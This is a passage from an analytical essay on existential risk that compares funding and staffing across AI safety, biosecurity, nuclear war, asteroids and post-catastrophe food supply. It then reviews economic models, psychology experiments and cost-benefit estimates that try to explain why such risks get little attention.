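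The map partly tests Bostrom's fear that new money would go to minor risks that suit established disciplines. He named several subjects that researchers might pass over, including machine superintelligence, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and totalitarianism. AI has since become the largest subject in the field, and emerging biotechnology has its own cluster, but nanotechnology and totalitarianism have none. Nuclear war has no cluster either, although researchers have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. This is most likely because of vocabulary, since people who work on nuclear strategy and arms control had their own terms and journals long before anyone wrote about existential risk.

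The field is also smaller than its number of papers suggests, because a few people write many of them. Small groups of authors produced most of the documents in two clusters, one on foundations and the other on food security and global resilience. Many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at four institutions: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60% of publications. About three-quarters of authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. In such a small field, a single event can change what gets studied. Output fell in 2020 even though papers on pandemics increased, perhaps because researchers had dropped other subjects to work on COVID-19.

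### Money and staff, hazard by hazard

The best recent figures on money come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. This grant-maker is probably the largest private funder of work on AI safety, and its commitments have grown very fast:

| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, including security and training new researchers | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
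| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Commitments can cover several years of spending, however. The total for 2026 includes $160 million to start Resolution, an organisation for AI alignment research, which will presumably take years to spend it. Other recent grants explicitly cover two or three years. For comparison, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the same funder's 2026 commitments to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, at $1 billion. AI safety now receives about as much from this funder as those programmes do.

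A much larger total comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field and scholar of technology culture who has spent years tracing the finances of groups that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt raised the total to nearly $3 billion, including projected sums. Critics have a motive to make the field look rich, but the figure is plausible given what the donors report. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 to 2026 alone come to about $1.5 billion. Weiss-Blatt's total covers many years and includes money that has not yet arrived, so it does not show what the field spends in a year.

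Staff numbers have grown more slowly than grants. Organisations devoted to AI safety employed about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Roughly 600 of those employed in 2025 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. These estimates are rough and leave out people who work on safety elsewhere. Of the 954 AI safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to an organisation or funder that specialises in the subject. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching alignment and control at about 1,000. This research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to contain them if they do not. The article estimates that only tens of people work directly on preventing someone from using AI to concentrate power.

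Totals for biosecurity spending depend on what counts as relevant. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention at $1 billion a year and all spending aimed at worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. For climate change, its text gives $1.6 trillion a year for all climate finance, but its chart gives $100 billion. Even if spending on worst-case pandemics is as high as $10 billion, climate change receives 10 or 160 times as much, depending on which total is used. The larger climate total presumably includes a lot of commercial investment, such as solar farms built for profit. Hospitals and vaccine factories would also help in a severe pandemic, and counting them would make pandemics look far better funded.

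Spending on nuclear risk is even harder to count. Private foundations gave roughly $50 million a year to the subject around 2020, and in 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest donors, announced it would leave the field. But the American government spends more than $2 billion a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, and the nuclear-armed states spend about $100 billion a year on their arsenals. Supporters of deterrence would count much of that $100 billion as money for preventing war, while opponents would say it adds to the danger.

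Governments pay for nearly all work on asteroids. NASA's programme to find objects near the Earth had a budget of about $4 million in 2009, and by 2019 the agency was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence. Some of this paid for DART, a spacecraft that crashed into a small asteroid in 2022 and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster.

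Research on feeding people after a catastrophe is much younger and smaller. Its cluster in the mapping study begins in 2015, and ALLFED's researchers are prominent in it. The subject has few obvious funders, because private donors who care about existential risk mostly fund work on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gave about $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and about $2 million to everything else.

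### Three meanings of neglect

People who call a problem neglected may mean that it gets little money or attention, either in absolute terms or relative to its stakes. In the relative sense, a problem with a billion-dollar budget can still be neglected if it threatens enough people. The term may also mean that the next researcher or dollar would achieve an unusual amount. Someone deciding where to work or give needs to know how much that next researcher or dollar would achieve, but the other two measures are easier to count and often serve as rough guides to it.

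AI safety was neglected in absolute terms in 2012 but no longer is. It can now expect more than $1 billion from a single private funder in one year, which few research fields can. To judge whether the field still gets little money for its stakes, the table divides yearly spending, in round figures, by the risks that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected by 2100. It assumes $2 billion a year for AI, since 80,000 Hours gave a figure of $1 billion before the recent growth, and the full $10 billion for pandemics. The last row compares NASA's $150 million with the risk from all natural hazards other than disease. A "catastrophe" is again an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

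| Yearly spending for each percentage point of risk | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $5.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Engineered pathogens | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Natural hazards | $37.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $3 billion | $1.7 billion |

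AI receives the least relative to its estimated risk in every column, although it receives more than ten times as much money as asteroids. This holds even on the superforecasters' figures, and it would still hold if only the $1 billion of philanthropic money counted as spending on pandemics. A field can therefore grow from almost nothing to billions of dollars and still receive little relative to its risk. The budget for asteroids is modest but large compared with the danger.

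Nuclear war's rank in this table depends heavily on which funding counts. It gets less than AI in every column if only the foundations' $50 million counts, but more than AI in three of the four if the American government's $2 billion does too.

These ratios are crude, because they are at least as uncertain as the forecasts they use and they compare spending with the risk that remains after people have already done some work. The risk from asteroids looks small partly because astronomers have searched the sky and found no large one on course to hit the Earth in the next century. A low ratio also does not show that more money would help. If nobody knew how to reduce a danger, even spending that was tiny relative to the stakes could be too high.

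How much good an extra dollar does depends on how fast returns diminish. If they diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, multiplying a field's budget by six cuts the value of an extra dollar to a sixth. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety grew by about that much between 2024 and 2026. If the whole field's budget had grown as fast, and an extra dollar for AI safety did 20 times as much good as a dollar for some other cause in 2024, it would still do about three times as much now. If it did only five times as much good then, it would now do slightly less than a dollar for the other cause. Rapid growth is therefore a reason for donors to compare causes again, though the ranking may not have changed.

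That pattern may not hold in a young field. Early funding may pay for training, data and equipment that make later work more productive, so returns can rise before they fall. The evidence on this for AI safety is mostly testimony. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to do them, and that its own shortage of staff is the main obstacle to giving more. It also expects to keep turning down many good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. If that is right, another capable researcher or grant-maker could achieve a great deal, while another dollar from a small donor might achieve less. Money can also increase the supply of people, though, by paying for training and for salaries that attract them from AI companies. But a funder's confidence in its own grants is weak evidence of how much they reduce the risk.

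### Which hazards are neglected in late 2026

Research on keeping AI systems under control is no longer neglected in absolute terms, but on most estimates it still gets few resources relative to its stakes. More money may soon be available. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Coefficient Giving is already making larger grants, partly so that organisations will be ready to use new donations. How much of this money will go to AI safety is unclear, and much of it depends on the value of a few companies, as The Next Web observed.

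A crash in that value would cut funding for other fields as well as AI safety. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that established donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth invested in AI. One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might be acceptable, because money for AI safety would matter less if AI were advancing more slowly. That reasoning doesn't apply to other fields that rely on the same donors, because falling share prices would not make an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war less likely.

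Within AI, the shortage of people looks worse for dangers other than loss of control. 80,000 Hours ranks the use of AI to concentrate power almost level with loss of control among the world's problems, yet counts only tens of people working directly on it. It counts a handful at most studying how people should treat AI systems that might be conscious. Now that AI safety has become a large field, the charity encourages people to look for problems as obscure as AI safety was in 2015. One good researcher could therefore make a noticeable difference to either subject. It is less certain that useful work is available, since nobody has yet shown which policies would prevent a powerful group from misusing AI.

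Defence against engineered pandemics gets less money relative to its stakes than asteroid defence if the tournament experts' estimate of extinction risk is right, and far more if the superforecasters' estimate is right. Total spending is sizeable, but probably only a small part of it is aimed specifically at the very worst pandemics. Public health budgets mostly go to common diseases, and measures that matter mainly in the worst cases, such as large stockpiles of good masks, have no regular market.

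Private donors neglect nuclear war. Governments do not, but some kinds of work may still get hardly any money. Officials can pay for inspections and for guarding uranium, but they have less reason to fund outside experts who criticise their strategy, many of whom foundations used to support. If returns diminish in the usual way, each remaining dollar achieves more after a major donor withdraws, as long as the experts have not yet left for other jobs.

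Asteroids are the least neglected existential risk. Astronomers have found most of the large ones, and further searching mainly turns up smaller objects that could destroy a city or a region. Governments have good reason to keep looking for these, but doing so has little to do with the survival of humanity.

Food supply after a catastrophe has one of the strongest claims to research priority. Few people work on it, and the same preparations would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. Some of the next steps are fairly cheap and concrete, such as the pilot trials of crops under simulated nuclear winter that researchers have proposed. The main doubt is whether governments would use the results, since a new way of growing food would save few people in the first year of a famine if nobody had prepared to expand it.

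## Economic theory and psychological experiments on why the risks get little attention

A useful measure may go unfunded because whoever pays for it gets little of the benefit. Safety from existential catastrophe is a public good, because no country can keep others from enjoying it and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Bostrom pointed out that the benefits of this one are shared across generations as well as countries, so even a world government would capture only the small part that goes to people now alive.

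Suppose a country with 4% of the world's eight billion people could spend $40 billion to lower the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000. In expectation, this would save 80,000 people now alive, 3,200 of them in that country. If its government will pay up to $10 million to save one of its citizens, the measure is worth $32 billion to that government, which is less than the cost. At the same value per life, the measure is worth $800 billion to the world's present population, twenty times the cost. If 25 such countries shared the bill, each would pay $1.6 billion for a benefit of $32 billion, but each would do better if the other 24 paid the whole bill.

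Counting future people makes the country's share of the benefit very small. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the measure saves 100 billion lives in expectation, and the 3,200 living citizens are about one in 30 million of them. If the per-century risk stays at one in six, as in Thorstad's pessimistic case, the total falls to about 600,000 lives, but the country's living citizens still get only half a per cent of the benefit. Future people would gladly pay for their own survival, but they have no way to trade with people alive today.

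A country may still pay for a public good alone if the price is low enough, which in the example means up to $32 billion. This helps explain why asteroids get attention, since any state with a space industry could build a defence that protects everyone. Giving up a dangerous technology is much harder, because a single country that refuses could undo the efforts of all the others.

Incentives within countries also favour neglect. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, described several in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Companies profit from more powerful technology, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to their rivals and to later generations. A politician who prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to. Individual voters gain little from studying the subject, because one vote hardly affects the outcome. These incentives explain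 why governments would underfund an effective measure, but they don't show that any particular measure is effective.

### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

People usually give less weight to benefits they may not live to enjoy. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, use this fact to argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. In their model, each person has a chance *m* of dying in any period, and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person with no other reason for impatience gives welfare in the next period a weight of

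(1 − M)(1 − m)

compared with welfare now. The two risks have the same effect, because a selfish person does not care whether anyone else survives. Someone who cares equally about every member of a family line also counts births, at a rate *b*, and the weight becomes

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only 1 − M remains. Someone in the family will still enjoy what a dead parent saved, so children make up for the risk of individual death but not for the risk of extinction, which kills parents and children together.

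Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which births only partly replace deaths because a child carries about half of a parent's genes. The table shows how much weight each version gives to a benefit 50 years away, assuming a stable population, a 1% yearly risk of death for each person and, in the selfish gene version, an exponent of one-half on the birth term.

| Whose welfare counts | Extinction risk of 0.2% a year | Extinction risk of 2% a year |
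|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| A genetic lineage | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| A whole family line | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The weight drops by about 60% in every row. Caring about descendants makes people more patient at any given level of extinction risk but does not reduce the effect of a rise in that risk.

The result assumes that both risks are constant and that people of every age are equally likely to die. It depends on the risk people believe in, which may be far from the true one. It also assumes that the date of extinction is uncertain. If people knew the date exactly, they would discount the years before it only for their own mortality.

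The model's most important simplification is that it leaves out spending on prevention. Growiec and Prettner discuss such spending separately and allow one exception to their paradox, since people might approve a measure if they believed it would lower the risk. This exception is large because it covers any preventive measure people trust.

Suppose people discount the future by 2% a year on top of the discount for extinction risk, and a measure would cut this year's extinction risk by a tenth. If they believe the risk is 0.2% a year, the measure has a 0.02% chance of saving a future worth about 45 years of present welfare, so it is worth 0.9% of one year's welfare. If they believe the risk is 2%, the future is worth only about 25 years, but the measure is ten times as likely to save it, so its value rises to 5%. Without the extra discounting, the two effects cancel, as they do in Thorstad's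 model. The paradox does hold for measures that cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, however high it is, and for investments that leave the risk unchanged, such as railways.

The model also explains present neglect of the risks poorly. Growiec and Prettner themselves think governments behave as if the risk were roughly zero, in which case fear of extinction cannot be making them impatient. They also cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. Adding a few tenths of a percentage point for extinction would hardly change that rate.

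### How lay people answer Parfit's question

Psychologists have tested a simpler explanation, that most people do not see extinction as very different from other huge disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used Parfit's three outcomes, but replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers classed those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

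The researchers randomly gave 1,251 British participants either the plain version or one of four variations. One replaced humans with zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. The "utopia" version said that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future, better than today in every way. They also tested all five versions on 855 Americans, and the plain and utopia versions on 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

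| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many participants had probably not been thinking about the distant future. The zebra and sterilisation versions suggest that sympathy for the victims also draws attention to immediate deaths, although the American result for sterilisation was weak enough to be due to chance.

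The shift may reflect different assumptions about the survivors' future rather than the correction of a moral mistake. The plain version did not specify whether the survivors would recover, while the reminder described recovery as possible and the utopia version guaranteed it. Someone who expected the surviving 20% to live in misery could reasonably answer the three versions differently without changing their values. After the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first difference was greater. Some of them may hold a person-affecting view.

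People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues took this as a hint that careful thought leads to Parfit's conclusion, but it is only a correlation. The result for people who put existential risk first is also ambiguous, because their view of extinction may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have learned it from others involved in it. The researchers recruited them partly through an effective altruism newsletter, and only 65 answered the main question.

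The original team conducted the American and Oxford reruns. The wider literature is small. ORI's *The End of the World*, which describes a research project that began in May 2025, calls it "scanty" and outlines plans for nationally representative surveys and experiments.

### Bad, fairly likely, but not the top priority

In a newer set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) examined how people's beliefs about extinction relate to their priorities. They surveyed people in the United States and China. About two-thirds in each country thought extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The median estimate of its probability was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants, though the difference could be due to chance. In one American sample,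 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

How much priority people gave to preventing human extinction depended on the question. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other goals, it came, on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. The median American guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on the problem and wanted it to spend 11%. That 2% would be more than $2 trillion a year, far more than the world actually spends, so some people may be calm because they think others are already dealing with the problem.

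Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These thresholds look extraordinarily high if future generations count, but less so if only deaths among people now alive do. A 30% chance of losing eight billion people within a century is an expected loss of 24 million lives a year, slightly more than heart disease and strokes cause. A 5% chance is an expected loss of four million a year. Someone who wanted the top priority to go to the biggest killer could therefore consistently choose a threshold near 30%.

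However, these percentages are sensitive to how the question is asked. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, members of the public gave far lower probabilities of extinction when they answered in odds instead of percentages. People may therefore have used "5%" to mean "unlikely", which would affect the comparison between the median estimate of 5% and the median threshold of 30%.

### Large numbers

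People often care little more about a huge loss than about a large one, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. Bostrom suspected that this effect is especially strong for extinction, and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people who would never hurt a child may respond to the idea of extinction with "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive".

Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale easier to grasp by asking half of 1,000 Americans to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. These participants gave the probability at which reducing that risk should become the top priority, then answered the same question about all of humanity. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. A 9.5% threshold is still high if every death counts equally, because a one-in-1,000 chance of losing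 eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, eight times as many as the certain loss of the city.

The lower threshold did not change what people wanted to fund. On a scale from −3 (strongly preferring other social problems) to +3 (strongly preferring extinction risk), the two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change priorities either, although most participants learned to do the calculations. The training did lower their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

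Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed rather than derived from their stated beliefs about probability and scale. But the training would also have no effect if people already weighed probabilities and stakes roughly as it taught. The lesson also lasted only 15 minutes, so it is a weak test of whether prolonged thought would change people's priorities.

### Dangers without precedent

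People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) calls this the "unavailability heuristic" and lists it, along with numbness towards mass death, among the causes of neglect. Research on ordinary risks gives the idea some support. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people who read the probability of a rare event tend to overweight it, while people who learn it through repeated experience tend to underweight it. Because nobody has experienced human extinction, people may underweight that risk too.

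Maier and colleagues then built a paid game that simulated extinction. In each of 100 rounds, 157 participants chose between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of winning one penny, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning ten pence and a 5% chance of ending all further winnings. In one version, players kept what they had already won. The risky lottery brings 4.25 pence more per round on average, but the average loss from ending the game early is 5% of expected future winnings. It becomes the better choice once those winnings fall below 85 pence, so the best strategy is to play safe for 56 rounds and take risks in the remaining 44.

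Players in this version took more risks as the end approached, but they changed too gradually and were too cautious overall. In the other version, where extinction also wiped out past winnings, players' choices were close to the best strategy. Ordinary people can therefore understand that extinction destroys a future, at least in a game with a hundred rounds and known odds.

A similar game varied the chance of extinction between 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and let players spend part of their winnings to lower it. According to *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players spent too much against the small risks and too little against the large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. This does not fit the simple claim that people neglect small chances of disaster. The games may differ from real life because players read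 the probabilities on a screen and may see their own game end.

People also divide money badly between several existential risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to split an imaginary $100 million among three. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40% = 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The 5-point improvement helps more than the 40-point one because it addresses the worse danger.

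Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the problem did not help, even when the researchers told participants how much full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each danger. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk.

This mistake matters much less at the probabilities most forecasters give. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both by 0.99 points, and raising the second by one point raises it by 0.90. The experiment also fixed the total budget, so its results can't explain why real budgets are small.

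### Bias or reasonable doubt?

People and governments may instead have good reasons for giving these risks little attention. A fire service can rely on long records of house fires, and Leigh puts the rate at about one a year for every 300 homes. Estimates of the risk from AI or engineered pathogens rest mostly on judgement, and they can be inflated by the way people choose which dangers to worry about. The blog post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* attributes this to the "optimizer's curse". For example, suppose that 100 possible threats each have a true probability of one in 10,000, and that analysts overestimate half of them tenfold and underestimate the rest tenfold. Anyone who picks the threats with the highest estimates will pick only from those that were overestimated.

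The size of this effect depends on how much of the variation between estimates is error. The effect is a good reason to distrust a long list of speculative threats from which someone has picked the worst, but a weaker reason to ignore nuclear weapons, whose capabilities plainly differ from those of most candidates. Leigh makes the opposite point, that official estimates may be too low because they omit dangers nobody has thought of. Neither argument is quantified, and a government could reasonably respond to both by funding research before anything larger.

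Doubts about solutions are harder to dismiss. Almost everyone Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought *something* could reduce the risk, but the researchers did not ask by how much, or whether anyone knew what to do. A person could answer yes and still think another billion dollars would achieve nothing. If so, ranking health care first is sensible, because hospitals are known to work.

CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of Wiener's argument, replies that the best case for acting early is that trial and error fails for such dangers, not uncertainty itself. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable only if the evidence can arrive before the catastrophe. This argument still does not identify a precaution that works.

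COVID-19 is a useful test because the doubts were small. SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks had shown that new diseases could spread, and everyone knew that masks and tests would be useful. Yet, as Leigh points out, many rich countries had too few of both by early 2020. Short political horizons can explain that failure, but scepticism about speculative dangers cannot. Asteroids are less informative because both theories can explain why governments fund the search for them. The evidence is good, which fits the theory of reasonable doubt, and one country can pay for the search alone, which fits the theory of public goods.

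Better experiments could separate doubt about solutions from insensitivity to scale. Researchers could describe the same danger to everyone but vary how well tested the proposed remedy is. If doubt about solutions causes the neglect, support should rise sharply for a proven remedy. They could also hold the probability and the remedy fixed and vary the number of living people at risk. Doubting the remedy is no reason to ignore that number, so people who gave the same answer for a million deaths and a billion would show insensitivity to scale. Varying the number of future people would be less revealing, because someone with a person-affecting view could consistently ignore them.

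Researchers should ask a version of Parfit's question that specifies the facts about recovery without promising a utopia, then have participants hear several hours of argument from both sides. If most people then agreed with Parfit, inattention would explain much of their first answer. Studies should also include officials who set budgets, since nearly all the present evidence comes from members of the public answering online. Historians could examine what such officials did when the evidence changed. If a ministry really ignored a danger because nobody could measure or reduce it, it should have spent more once somebody could.

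## Cost-benefit studies that count only people alive today

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. Some economists and philosophers argue that the same method justifies spending far more on reducing existential risk, even without counting the benefits to future generations.

The value of a statistical life measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not what a person is worth, or what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by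 observing how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

For a population of 330 million Americans and a value of $10 million each, cutting the risk that they all die by 0.1 percentage points is worth

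330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 American lives in expectation, a benefit worth $10,000 per American. This estimate assumes that the risk is at least 0.1 percent and that some policy can reduce it by that much. A policy that achieved a hundredth of that reduction would be worth $33 billion.

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the reduction in risk also assumes that people can afford to pay the resulting amount. That value comes from choices about tiny risks and modest payments. At the same rate, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 per person, about 12% of a year's economic output per American. A cut of one full point would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output. As the payment grows, people have to give up things that matter more to them, so they will pay less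 for each further reduction in risk. Simple multiplication is therefore most reliable for small cuts.

### Early estimates for asteroids

The judge and economist Richard Posner used this method in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Walsh (2017) recounts in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids* that Posner valued a life at $2 million and considered an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion. At a probability of one in 250,000 per year, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, which is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk.

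*Reducing the risk of human extinction* (Matheny, 2007) based its main estimate on all future lives and found that asteroid defence could save a year of life for about $2.50, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Matheny also made a separate estimate for people who expect humanity to die out within a generation anyway. Even then, ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) contrasts this with a calculation that values every present and future life at only $50,000 and gives $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world economy.

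Matheny's main estimate counts future lives to get a low cost per life, then compares that cost with the spending limits governments use for living citizens. Shulman and Thornley object to combining the two approaches because a government that funded everything passing this test would spend much more than most of its citizens would accept.

Estimates differ widely even when they leave out future generations. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that $1 billion a year would be worth spending on asteroids. Boslough (2019) reconstructs his assumptions as a strike every few million years that would kill a billion people, each valued at several million dollars, and cost a decade of world output. Rees's figure is lower than Posner's mainly because the strike he considers is roughly ten times rarer. Boslough also objects that people value lives, ecosystems and historic cities too differently for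 anyone to price them objectively. That is a good reason not to treat $12 billion as a fact, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on safety, even if it refuses to set a price on what might be lost.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, which gives a total risk of 17% over the next century and about 1.85% over the next decade. On these estimates, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

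They propose that the American government pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear risk reduction and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Its value follows in four steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the 0.1-point cut by each American's 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe, and by 330 million people | 181,500 lives |
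| Value each life at $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Discount by 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Keep the 80% of the benefit that goes to Americans already alive | $517 billion |

Most of these inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of life and a high discount rate, and assume the government pays everything at the start while the benefit comes only at the end. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, the package is worth about $8 trillion, or 20 times its cost.

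The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. If only living Americans are counted, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.077 percentage points, about 4% of the 1.85% risk. If the risk were 0.2%, the package would have to remove almost 40% of it to break even. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the claim but gives no independent reason to believe it.

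The evidence is better for the pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and cutting it by a fifth is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year. The proposed pandemic measures cost slightly less than that a year. They make up about $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and AI and nuclear war account for up to $10 billion each. Most of the package could therefore pay for itself by preventing disasters from which humanity would recover.

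The AI part is out of date. Ten billion dollars over a decade is $1 billion a year, ten times what Shulman and Thornley thought the world was spending. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, so the cheapest and most effective measures may already have funding.

### How much to spend on the risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much a purely selfish society should spend to avoid a 1% risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the $100,000 that each American should be willing to pay to avoid such a risk, which comes to roughly 5% of economic output a year when spread over 20 years. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of output during COVID-19, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones doubts this was the ideal amount.

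Jones then built a model in which spending lowers the risk, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The main case assumes a one-time risk of 1% at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending in this case is 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the best level averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, generally those where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

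These results do not fit the value of life that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to spending. By direct arithmetic, even the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

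The simple estimate of 5% a year does not have this problem, but it is an upper limit, because spending that much would be worthwhile only if it removed nearly all of the risk.

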